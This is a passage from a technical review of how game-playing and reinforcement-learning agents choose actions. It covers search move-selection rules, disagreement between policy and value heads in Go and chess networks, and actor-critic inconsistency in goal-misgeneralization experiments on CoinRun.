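Suppose move A has 1,000 visits and a search value of 0.55, while move B has 3 visits and a search value of 0.70. Values again run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The strength of the evidence for B depends on how much single evaluations vary. AlphaGo averaged its value network's output with the result of a quick game played from the position to the end. In an even position, the randomness of that result alone gives the evaluations a standard deviation of 0.25, so 0.3 is a reasonable estimate of the total standard deviation.

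The standard error is then 0.3/√1,000, or about 0.01, for A, and 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, for B. B's lead of 0.15 is smaller than B's standard error. If B were really worth 0.55, three evaluations would average 0.70 or more about 19% of the time.

The evidence for B is weaker still if B is just the highest-valued of many moves with few visits. Suppose 20 moves have three visits each and are really worth 0.45. Each has a 7% chance of averaging 0.70 or more, but the chance that at least one does is 79%. A program that plays the move with the highest value would then usually pick one that is worse than A. The uncertainty is also larger than the formula gives, because positions reached through the same move are similar and the value network may make the same error on all of them.

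The table shows what each rule gives here, with k = 2, and in the earlier example of a 100-simulation search with a strong prior for move A:

| Rule | A: 1,000 visits at 0.55; B: 3 at 0.70 | A: 75 visits at 0.50; B: 25 at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value | B | B |
| Most visits | A | A |
| Both at once | Search longer | Search longer |
| Highest lower bound | A (0.53 against 0.35) | B (0.48 against 0.43) |
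| Sampling, T = 1 | A 99.7% of the time | A 75% of the time |

In the first case, more search would soon show which move is better. PUCT would give B the next simulation, because B's value is well above A's and A's exploration bonus has shrunk to less than 0.04. A gap like this therefore tends to appear when the search finds B just before time runs out. If B's value stayed at 0.70, B would need 998 more visits to overtake A's visit count, but only 10 more for its lower bound to pass A's.

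A move can also keep the highest visit count for some time after the search finds a refutation. The Go forum thread *How does LZ decide which move to play?* describes this happening when Leela Zero discovers late that its favorite move fails. Suppose the favorite has 900 visits averaging 0.58 when the search finds a reply that makes it worth 0.30. It takes another 360 visits at 0.30 to bring the average down to 0.50, and by then the move has 1,260 visits. A rival move worth 0.50 now has the same value but may have hundreds fewer visits. If the search stops there, a program that chooses by visit count will play the refuted move.

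### The lower bound in Go engines

Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero, began using lower confidence bounds in version 0.17. Its release notes list the change as an improvement in choosing the move to play but don't include a measure of how much stronger it made the program. Wu used the same kind of rule for both KataGo and Leela Zero in matches "to improve match strength", but didn't report its effect separately.

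KataGo's *Releases* page reports that a later, smoother version of the bound gave a "mild strength improvement" in searches with few visits. The page gives no number for that improvement, though it estimates that two other changes to the search, better default parameters and a new way of scoring untried moves, were together worth 15 to 40 Elo points. The developers evidently found the lower bound useful, but these documents do not show how many more games KataGo wins by using it.

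A lower bound protects against averages based on too few evaluations, but it cannot correct an error that the value network makes repeatedly. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, compared the program's choices in Go endgame puzzles with those of an exact solver. In one puzzle, the only winning move should have had a value of 1, but the estimated win rates and lower bounds of all moves stayed below 0.4, even in searches of more than 200,000 visits. After 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move. In another puzzle, the losing moves kept high win rates and lower bounds, and KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one as the search grew longer. Neither visits nor lower bounds could have reliably identified the right move in these positions.

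### Gumbel AlphaZero

The rules so far leave the search unchanged and differ only in how they use its results. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) also redesigned the search at the root. They argue that PUCT suits problems in which every trial counts toward the total reward. At the root only the final choice matters, so the program should use its simulations to find a good move, even if many of them go to moves it will reject.

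Gumbel AlphaZero first draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution for each legal move and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior probability. The move with the highest total is an exact random sample from the policy, and the top 16 moves are a sample of 16 different moves, drawn without replacement.

The program compares these moves by sequential halving. It divides its simulations equally among several phases. In each phase, it visits all remaining moves equally often, then drops the worse half. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, there are four phases. Each move gets about 3 visits in the first phase, and the remaining moves get 6, 12 and 25 more in the later ones. Cazenave had earlier applied sequential halving within a search tree, starting from all possible moves instead of a sample.

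The ranking uses the score

g(a) + ln P(a) + (50 + n_max) Q(a)

where n_max is the visit count of the most visited move and Q(a) is a search value between 0 and 1. These are the settings for Go and chess. The two finalists have about 46 visits each, so visit counts cannot separate them, and the program plays the one with the higher score. A lead of 0.1 in search value is then worth 9.6 points, while a prior of 90% against 10% is worth only 2.2. A move with three lucky evaluations can survive the first phase, but it has to keep its lead through dozens more.

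The design is meant to guarantee that the search's choice is, on average, at least as good as a move sampled from the policy head. Danihelka and colleagues give a small example in which a search does worse than sampling. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and values of 0, 0 and 1. Sampling from the policy gives an average value of 0.2. With two simulations, a program that evaluates the two most probable moves and plays the better one gets 0, because it never evaluates the third.

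Ordinary AlphaZero fails in the same way here. Without exploration noise, PUCT gives the first two moves one simulation each and would not try the third until the fourth simulation. After two simulations, the visit shares are 50%, 50% and 0%. Training the policy head to match these shares exactly would lower its expected reward from 0.2 to zero. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior at the root, which sometimes makes the search try neglected moves. But the noise doesn't guarantee a better policy, and it can make an already optimal one worse.

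In the same example, Gumbel AlphaZero includes the third move in its sample of two about 49% of the time. When it does, it almost always plays that move, so its expected reward is about 0.49.

The general proof starts with the move a that has the highest g(a) + ln P(a), which is a fair sample from the policy. Adding the value term changes the choice only if some other move gains more from that term than a does. The term rises with Q, so that other move must have a higher value. The choice therefore stays the same or improves, whatever the random numbers are. The proof requires accurate search values, and the program must use the same random numbers for picking the sample and for ranking it.

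AlphaZero's training target gives unvisited moves a probability of zero. Gumbel AlphaZero instead assigns them the policy's average value and then adjusts every move's prior according to its value. If it visited only the first two moves in the example, its target would put almost all the probability on the unvisited third move, because the first two are both worth less than the average of 0.2.

Danihelka and colleagues tested the design mainly on MuZero. On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed to learn with four or fewer, and the Gumbel version learned with two. The advantage disappeared with more simulations. At 400 per move, the Gumbel versions did at least as well as MuZero on full-size Go and about as well as AlphaZero in chess.

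These experiments changed the search, the final choice and the training target together, so they don't isolate the effect of the final-move rule. Grill and colleagues came closer to isolating it in their tests on MuZero, where changing only the rule for acting made little difference. Danihelka and colleagues also kept the old rule of sampling moves in proportion to visits for the first 30 moves of each self-play game, and their agents benefited from it.

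### Do visit counts override the values?

In the outlier example, choosing by visits can be the better way to follow the values. Suppose that moves with a prior as low as B's are typically worth 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one such move to another. The standard formula for combining this expectation with the three evaluations gives the evaluations a weight of

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.3²/3) = 0.25

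The best estimate of B's value is then 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.51. A's estimate hardly changes from 0.55 because it is based on 1,000 evaluations. A program that maximized expected value would therefore also play A. The value gap of 0.15 for this choice in the raw search values disappears once the estimates are corrected.

Uncertainty explains the choice less well in the 100-simulation example, where move B has both the higher value and the higher lower bound, and A has more visits only because of its prior. Playing A may still be wise if that prior reflects good evidence from earlier searches, but the program is then relying on its policy over its current value estimates. In the late-refutation example, the extra visits come from evaluations that the search later showed to be wrong.

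Some visits are not evidence that a move is good. In training, KataGo gives each move it has tried at the root at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the prior after added noise and N is the total number of visits. With a prior of 5% and 800 visits, that is about 9 visits. Before training the policy head, KataGo subtracts these forced visits from the counts of moves that did not turn out well. When Wu removed both the forced visits and the subtraction, the program needed about 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same strength.

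Someone with the full search record can often tell these cases apart. If the most visited move also has the highest lower bound, caution about limited evidence is enough to explain the choice. If another move has a higher lower bound, the more likely explanation is the prior, forced exploration or outdated evaluations.

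## Measured disagreement between policy and value heads in game-playing networks

A program that searches can play well even if its network's policy and value heads contradict each other, because the search may correct the errors of either head. Researchers therefore have to measure the disagreement by examining the network's outputs in individual positions. They have mostly chosen positions where they know the best move, so that they can also tell which head is wrong.

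### Correct moves beside wrong values

In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so a computer can work out the result of perfect play from a given position and compare it with the network's estimate. The researchers attribute the contradictions they found between the policy and value heads to AlphaZero's loss, which has no term for consistency between the two.

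A check of every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe found large errors in the value head of a program that had learned to play perfectly. In some positions the policy favored a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the largest possible squared error is 4, and the squared error was above 3 in about 4% of positions. Errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. A program that plays well seldom reaches the positions that follow bad moves, so its value head gets little training on them.

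The two larger games have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues searched for positions the value head misjudged. They ran 100,000 games of self-play in which the program always played the move its search rated least probable, then kept the late positions where the value head's squared error was above 1.

| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
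| Mean squared value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Mean squared value error, modified training | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| KL divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| KL divergence, modified training | 0.327 | 0.425 |

The KL divergence compares the program's policy with one built from its value estimates. Every position in the table already had a large value error, so the averages do not show how often the policy and values conflict in ordinary play.

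In the modified training, the program picks some of its self-play moves by search and samples the rest at random, favoring moves that lead to positions with higher estimated values. It also adds a rotated, mirrored or color-swapped copy of each position to its training data, choosing the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's. The modified program learned as quickly as AlphaZero on the 4×4 board and more quickly in Connect Four.

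Grupen and colleagues define the policy in this comparison by the visit counts after a search, not by the policy head's output. The search used 25 simulations per move in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four. It uses the value head's evaluations, but near the end of a game it also reaches finished games, whose results it takes directly from the rules. The divergence may therefore be high because the search found the true result and the value head did not, even if the policy head made the same mistake.

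### Testing the divergence measure

The value-based policy gives each move a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the estimated value of the resulting position for the player who moved. Because v lies between −1 and 1 and the formula has no temperature, the highest-valued move is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the lowest-valued one.

Suppose that one move wins, three moves lose, and the value head is exactly right. The winning move then has a probability of

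e / (e + 3e⁻¹) = 0.711

A perfect policy always plays the winning move, so its divergence is −ln 0.711 = 0.34. Perfect values and a perfect policy therefore don't score zero. Other cases with four legal moves give these results:

| True results of the moves | Estimated values | Policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wins, three lose | Correct | Always plays the winning move | 0.34 |
| One wins, three lose | Correct | Plays the winning move 71% of the time | 0 |
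| One wins, three lose | Correct | Picks at random | 0.45 |
| One wins, three lose | Correct | Always plays the same losing move | 2.34 |
| One wins, three lose | All reversed | Always plays the winning move | 3.14 |
| All four win | Correct | Always plays the same winning move | 1.39 |

The measure gives high scores to severe contradictions, but it barely separates a perfect policy from a random one. It gives its best score to a policy that plays a losing move 29% of the time. A policy that always plays the same one of four equally good moves scores 1.39, almost the same as the 1.41 that AlphaZero averaged in 4×4 tic-tac-toe.

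The perfect policy's score also rises with the number of legal moves. If only one of M moves wins, the score is ln(1 + (M − 1)e⁻²). For the seven columns of Connect Four this is 0.59, higher than the average of 0.425 after the modified training. Late positions often have fewer open columns and may have several good moves, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show that a lower divergence need not mean a better match between choices and values.

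Grupen and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero that started its tic-tac-toe games from random positions, so that it saw the whole game. This version had much smaller value errors than standard AlphaZero but higher divergence. The researchers take this to mean that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. The formula would also produce this result if both the values and the policy were close to perfect.

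Dividing the values by a temperature of 0.25 would lower the perfect policy's score to 0.001 and raise the random policy's to about 4.6. The score for choosing among four equally good moves would stay at 1.39 at any temperature. The value gap avoids both problems because it is zero whenever the chosen move has the highest estimated value.

The modified training roughly halved the value errors, so part of the fall in divergence probably comes from more accurate value estimates. The rest could come from a less decisive policy, but the averages do not separate the two effects.

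### Solutions that disappear inside the network

In the 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the policy and value heads of a much stronger program, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), without its search. The network has 15 layers, which feed both heads. To see how the choice of move develops, they switched off the contributions of all layers after a given layer and passed the result to the policy head. This gives a full set of move probabilities for each layer.

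They applied the method to puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each of which has one clearly winning line. In many of them, a middle layer gave the solution the highest probability, but the final output ranked another move first. They call these "forgotten puzzles".

The main tests used 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a database of about 900,000. To ensure that the puzzles were hard, a weaker network had to give the solution's first move a probability below 5%. To ensure that Leela's full network could follow the winning line after the first move, it had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. A similar selection of puzzles that the network solves contained 23,601 positions.

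These filters make forgotten puzzles look more common than they are. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the study's figures imply that about 450 of the puzzles it failed were forgotten puzzles. In the rest of the failures, no layer had found the solution. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks.

In the selected set, 87.3% of the lost solutions involve a sacrifice, more than three quarters begin with a check, and almost half end in checkmate. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network's final choice is a quiet move instead.

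The middle layers' correct answers could have been lucky guesses. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues looked for a mechanism that Erik Jenner and colleagues had found in the same network in 2024, which carries information about a later move in the winning line back to the first move. They found it in the forgotten puzzles too. Among puzzles where it was active and the next-to-last layer still ranked the solution first, cutting one connection in this mechanism removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 5.8% for the strongest other connection in the same part of the network. So in at least some forgotten puzzles, the network had used information about later moves to find a solution that its output did not select.

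### One position and the positions that follow it

In 97.0% of the selected puzzles, the value head assigns a higher chance of winning to the position after the solution than to the one after the network's chosen move, so a one-step lookahead almost always disagrees with the policy head. The network already handles the later moves of these puzzles well, so the percentage may be lower for its other mistakes.

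The value head's estimate for the puzzle position itself fits the policy head's choice. Averaged over all puzzles, the estimates are:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move: win | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Before the move: draw | 42.1% | 21.6% |
| Before the move: loss | 36.3% | 15.4% |
| After the solution: win | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The 21.6% is an average probability, not the share of puzzles in which the value head predicts a win. Before the move, the value head on average assigns a higher probability to a loss than to a win. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the heads do not contradict each other on the same input. The value head gives a high chance of winning only after the sacrifice has been played.

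To check whether the estimates fit together, they also weighted the value head's estimate after each move by the policy head's probability for that move. This gave an average chance of winning of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. The policy head gives the solution move an average probability of 16.9%, and that move accounts for 56% of the computed chance of winning.

The contradiction appears only when someone compares the values of the states that follow each choice, as at the junction in the first section. To compare them in chess, an outside program has to make each legal move and run the network again on every resulting position. The policy head gets only the position before the move.

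One of the study's examples shows how large the resulting gap can be. The solution is to give up a rook by capturing on g4. Layer 10 gives this move 88% and the next-to-last layer 61%, but the final output gives it only 12%:

| Move | Policy | Win after the move | Loss after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes on g4 (solution) | 12.1% | 97.9% | 0.2% |
| Rook to f1, check | 40.4% | 0.8% | 73.6% |
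| Rook to h1 | 23.0% | 0.9% | 63.3% |

On a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the value gap for the network's first choice is about 1.7 out of a possible 2. The value head ranks the solution correctly but scores the two quieter moves too low, which the chess engine Stockfish rates as nearly even.

Before the move, the value head estimates only a 4.5% chance of winning from this position. The policy head assigns the solution a probability of 0.121, and the value head estimates a 97.9% chance of winning after it, so the solution alone should contribute 0.121 × 97.9%, or about 12%, to the computed estimate. The direct and computed estimates match closely on average over thousands of puzzles, but the match can fail in a single one.

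Although the two heads agree on the puzzle position, both appear to miss the same sacrifice. The value head is trained to predict the results of games in which both sides search, and a search nearly always finds the solution in these puzzles. If the program plays the solution about 93% of the time and then wins 76% of the time, as its own estimates suggest, its chance of winning is at least 70%. The value head's estimate of 21.6% is far too low by this standard.

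The two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse. Grupen and colleagues introduce their subject with a single position in which the policy favors a winning move while the value head predicts a loss, but their divergence measure uses the values of the positions after each move. The first comparison reveals a contradiction only if outside knowledge establishes that the move wins. Otherwise, the two outputs could be consistent, because a policy can strongly favor the best defense in a position that the value head correctly rates as lost. The second comparison, which uses lookahead, doesn't need outside knowledge because it compares the policy's ranking of the moves with the value head's ranking.

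### Why the final output drops the solution

The last layer causes much of the forgetting. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first just before that layer. But the layer still makes the network much stronger overall. In games between versions of the network with different numbers of layers, the full network had an Elo rating of 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670.

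Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned bias toward safe moves. They used the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, to describe the moves that each layer favored. Early and middle layers tended to favor moves that create threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then changed the network's internal activity to weaken its tendency to favor moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They calculated which direction of change would strengthen this tendency, then shifted the activity at the next-to-last layer in the opposite direction. The solve rate on the general puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the best setting, the network solved 519 more puzzles and failed on 129 it had solved before. On the selected forgotten puzzles, excluding those used to choose the setting,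 it found 71.7% of the solutions. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects.

This is good evidence that a bias toward safety contributes to the lost solutions. But the intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. It could also work by favoring forcing moves, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice.

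Sandmann and colleagues examined this possibility by measuring how closely each evaluation term was related to such moves. Three of the four safety terms improved the results more than expected from that relationship. The puzzles still favor the intervention, because sacrifices work far more often in them than in ordinary games.

### Whether training would have corrected the error

AlphaZero's policy head can learn to rank a worse move first if its training searches are short and the prior favors that move. This could explain the forgotten puzzles, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's self-play training on each puzzle with the original settings. On the forgotten puzzles, the search stopped after a median of 861 visits.

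On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the solution, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution, but they probably never did. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the network learned a habit that works well in the positions it trained on and also applies it in rare positions where it fails. If so, the policy head's error comes from a failure to generalize rather than from its training target.

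The playing engine also recovers the solution if it has time. They compared the normal engine with one that took its policy from the next-to-last layer but kept the normal value head. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which each engine played the solution's first move:

| Positions in the search | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | 0 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 99.1 |
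| Forgotten puzzles, next-to-last layer | 43.7 | 75.3 | 86.4 | 94.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| Solved puzzles, next-to-last layer | 76.7 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.97 | 99.99 |

When the engine is limited to evaluating one position, it does no search and plays the policy head's first choice. The normal policy scores zero on the forgotten puzzles only because the researchers chose puzzles it gets wrong. On the two sets combined, it plays the right first move in 73% of puzzles, compared with 68% for the next-to-last layer.

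Eight positions are enough for the normal engine to solve more than half of the forgotten puzzles, because the value gap after a sacrifice is often very large. In the rook example, once the search tries the capture, the move's value is so far above those of the other moves that it will receive nearly all of the next visits. The difficulty is that a low prior delays the first try.

Recovery depends on the value head correctly evaluating the position after the move. In 49 puzzles, the most visited move in the training search was not the solution. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search visited the solution only a few times.

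### Leela in solved chess endgames

Puzzles test unusual positions, and the researchers had picked out the failures. *On the Road to Perfection?*, by Haque, Wei and Müller, instead tested Leela on every endgame position with three or four pieces, kings included, in which the choice of move could change the result. Tablebases, which store the result of perfect play, supplied the correct answers. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

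The four-piece endgames contained about 20.6 million such positions. The combined error rates were as follows:

| | Policy head alone | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network, early in training | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network's policy head made 47,581 mistakes and the search made 714, so the search must have corrected at least 46,867 of the policy head's mistakes and replaced at most 714 correct choices with wrong ones. With the weak network, the search made more mistakes than the strong network's policy head did alone, so 400 simulations did not make up for poor training.

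Some groups of positions are harder than the averages suggest. In queen-against-rook endgames, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the strong policy head made mistakes in 2% of those. With 400 simulations, the rate fell to 0.03%. The policy head also made more errors in positions with rare solution lengths. This resembles Grupen's finding that value errors are highest in rarely visited positions, though Haque and colleagues measured rarity in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

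Error rates compare each part of the program with the truth, not with each other. To see how the parts interact, Haque and colleagues followed the search in four positions. The table gives the prior of each move and the value head's estimate for the position after it:

| Endgame | Correct move | Main wrong move | What the search did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 9.7%, value 0.348 | 10.7%, value 0.007 | Switched to the correct move after a few simulations |
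| Pawn against rook | 28.4%, value 0.850 | 32.3%, value 0.914 | Chose the wrong move until about 12,000 simulations |
| Queen against queen | 7.3%, value 0.271 | 7.0%, value 0.283 | Chose the wrong move at first, then the correct one |
| Pawn against pawn | 35.6%, value 0.105 | 34.8%, value 0.146 | Chose the wrong move until about 2,700 simulations |

In the first position, the value head is right and the policy head is wrong, as in the forgotten puzzles. In the second, the heads agree on a move that gives up the win. In the last two, the policy head is right, but a short search follows the value head and picks a worse move. We therefore can't tell from whether the heads agree which of them, if either, is right.

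The last two disagreements are also very small, with the wrong move leading by about 0.01 in one and 0.04 in the other. The gap in the rook sacrifice is 1.7, and a rank test would miss this difference in size.

In the pawn endgame, the value head slightly misjudges the positions right after each move, and the search has to go much deeper to find positions that the value head evaluates correctly. After about 2,200 simulations, the search is deep enough to confirm the win, and the correct move's search value rises sharply. Longer searches fix both spoiled choices.

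### KataGo against an exact solver

In Go, more search does not always help. On the endgame puzzles of Husna and Müller, KataGo's strong network had these average success rates over five runs:

| Test set | Positions | Policy alone | Search with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearly separated areas | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played endings | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
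| Simplified versions of one large puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The first two sets are harder because most of their positions have only one or two winning moves, while many in the other sets have between four and ten. On the hard puzzles, the policy head sometimes gave a losing move a high probability. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024), a thesis on the same experiments, reports that in the worst case the policy head gave a losing move a probability 0.49 higher than that of any winning move.

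Husna and Müller then doubled the number of search visits ten times, up to 102,400. The weak network's success rate on the puzzles rose steadily, though only to about 60% on the hard ones, while the strong network's rose at first and then fell.

The fall is weaker evidence than the results from the 20.6 million chess positions. Each hard set has only 22 puzzles, so one changed answer moves the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. But the earlier puzzle, in which KataGo switched from a winning move to a losing one, shows that a longer search can overturn a correct choice when the value estimates are wrong throughout the part of the tree it explores.

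In a full game, one small error is enough to lose a narrow advantage. Using a search of 500 visits, KataGo won 90.8% of its games against the solver when it started from winning positions in the perfectly played endings.

Finding a winning move can also be measured separately from ranking the winning moves in the Go puzzles. In 345 positions from the large puzzle, the solver could identify a move with the greatest local gain. The strong policy head chose a winning move in all of them, but chose one with the greatest local gain in only 72.8%. If only the result counts, all winning moves have the same value, so any difference between their estimated win rates is an error, and a policy that ranks them differently from those estimates has not made a worse choice.

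## Actor and critic outside their training conditions

Leela's policy head probably failed on the forgotten puzzles because such positions were rare in its training. Other researchers have deliberately produced similar failures by training an agent under one set of conditions and testing it under another. The actor and the critic then both have to extrapolate, and PPO's training rule doesn't make them do so in the same way.

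### An agent that runs past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration that an agent's actor and critic can disagree outside their training conditions. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the researchers put it in a random reachable place. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end.

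Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but appears to use them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have a capability failure instead.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ|d) η(d)

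An agent's path can be explained as the pursuit of a reward or as the result of fixed rules for reacting to observations. Under the first explanation, a path's probability is the chance that an agent pursuing a given reward function would take it, averaged over possible reward functions with prior weights. The second explanation averages in the same way over possible fixed rules. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a negative log-probability (lower means more probable) of 14.1 under the first explanation and 30 under the second, so it counted as goal-directed. For a path that failed through lack of skill, the figures were 72 and 69, so the second explanation fit slightly better.

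This definition applies to paths, and a critic does not take any, so we can speak of a critic's goal only if we assume some way of turning its estimates into behavior.

In the training levels, going to the coin and going to the right earned the same reward, so training could not favor one over the other. Misgeneralization fell sharply when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the basic result and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return was more robust than training on random levels. These results all concern the actor's behavior.

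### What raises the critic's estimate

Langosco and colleagues examined what the critic had learned by collecting its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though the coin may have had some influence. In training, there was always a coin near the end of the level, so the critic could predict the reward from the wall alone.

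The coin may have had some influence on the actor. Even when every training coin was at the end, the agent missed the moved coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

### A wall the agent can pass through

An agent that seeks the end wall and an agent that moves right behave alike as long as the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. They reasoned that an actor consistent with its critic would stay at the wall, or return to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right. In the episode they present as typical, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been in training.

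They conclude that the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the intended goal, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value the wall. They attribute this to different inductive biases, which are tendencies to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the training data.

This agent's behavior is well established. It kept going in all 114 episodes, so if the episodes were independent, it is unlikely to stop more than about 2.6% of the time. It is much less certain that the actor and critic have different goals. A PPO actor selects actions without using its critic, so a high value estimate at the wall cannot keep the agent there.

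An accurate critic's estimates would also peak just before the wall in the training levels. With the discount factor of 0.999, a coin 200 steps away is worth 8.2, or 6.5 if the agent dies on the way 20% of the time. In the last position before the coin, moving right earns 10, and waiting one step first is worth 9.99. The state value therefore rises until the last step before the coin, where the best action is still to move right. A high estimate there predicts the reward for moving right, the same move that takes the agent into the permeable wall, so the first step through the wall is consistent with the critic's estimate.

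The actor and critic begin to disagree once the agent has passed the wall and received no reward. The critic's estimate is now lower than it was at the wall, so a lookahead would favor going back, but the actor continues to the right. This is a real disagreement as defined in the first section. But neither the actor nor the critic trained on positions beyond the wall, so no reward ever corrected their outputs there. If no coin lies ahead, an agent that always runs right will earn nothing, so the correct state value is zero on both sides of the wall. The critic's error is then larger at the wall, where its estimate peaks, than beyond it.

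Besides different inductive biases, the different tasks of the actor and critic could also explain why they relied on different features. In these agents, the two were separate outputs on top of one shared image-processing network, so they received the same features but learned different things from them. Right is the correct direction almost everywhere in the training levels, so the actor could do well without locating the end. The critic had to predict how likely the reward was and how soon it would come, and the end wall helps with that. Garcin and colleagues make a similar point about what each part needs in their assembly-line example.

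An agent with more accurate value estimates may also generalize less well under milder changes, such as new levels of the same game. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much return an agent loses on new levels, and this limit rises with how much information the actor's features contain about which training level the agent is in. Raileanu and Fergus, in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. The agents trained on more levels ended with larger value errors but did better on new levels. This correlation is weak evidence that accurate values cause poor generalization, because adding levels makes the values harder to predict and separately helps the actor.

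### Training several critics

No one seems to have published a replication of the permeable-wall test. Several experiments could help determine whether the actor and critic have different goals or the critic's value estimates are untrained in those conditions, and later studies have carried out parts of these experiments.

One test would be to train several critics on the same agent's experience, each from a different random starting point. If their estimates beyond the wall differed widely, the drop in the original critic's estimate would be an accident of extrapolation. If their estimates all fell in the same way, the drop would come from the training data or the network design, although it could still be an error.

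*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) tests whether disagreement between critics indicates unreliable estimates. The researchers moved recorded actions toward random ones in six steps and compared two critics' estimates with actual returns from running the agent. Across the six steps, the critics' disagreement and their error had a rank correlation of 0.943, meaning the two rankings differed only by one swap of neighbors. The test covered one puzzle task and changed the agent's actions rather than its surroundings, so it supports the method but does not settle the CoinRun case.

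A critic's design also affects its errors in unfamiliar situations. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares an ordinary critic for language models with one that reasons in text before giving its estimate. The reasoning critic's squared error was modestly lower on familiar problems and less than half the ordinary critic's on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems further from the training data. The ordinary critic also became less reliable as the actor moved away from its starting point. A different critic might therefore have given quite different values beyond the CoinRun wall.

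### Changing one feature at a time

A second experiment would change the wall, the coin and the agent's position separately and record the outputs of the actor and the critic. If the actor depended on direction and the critic on the wall across many layouts, this would support the idea that they have two stable targets. If they disagreed only when the agent was beyond the wall, this would suggest that the critic's value estimates there were untrained.

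Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this for a critic. They trained a PPO agent on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and edited single features of a scene while keeping the rest fixed. For each edit, they predicted how the critic should rank the resulting scenes:

| Scene that should have the highest value | Alternatives | Predicted ranking found | Chance level |
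|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, agent has an iron pickaxe | Either or both missing | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron present, agent has a stone pickaxe | Either or both missing | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | Unripe plant | 99.31% | 50% |

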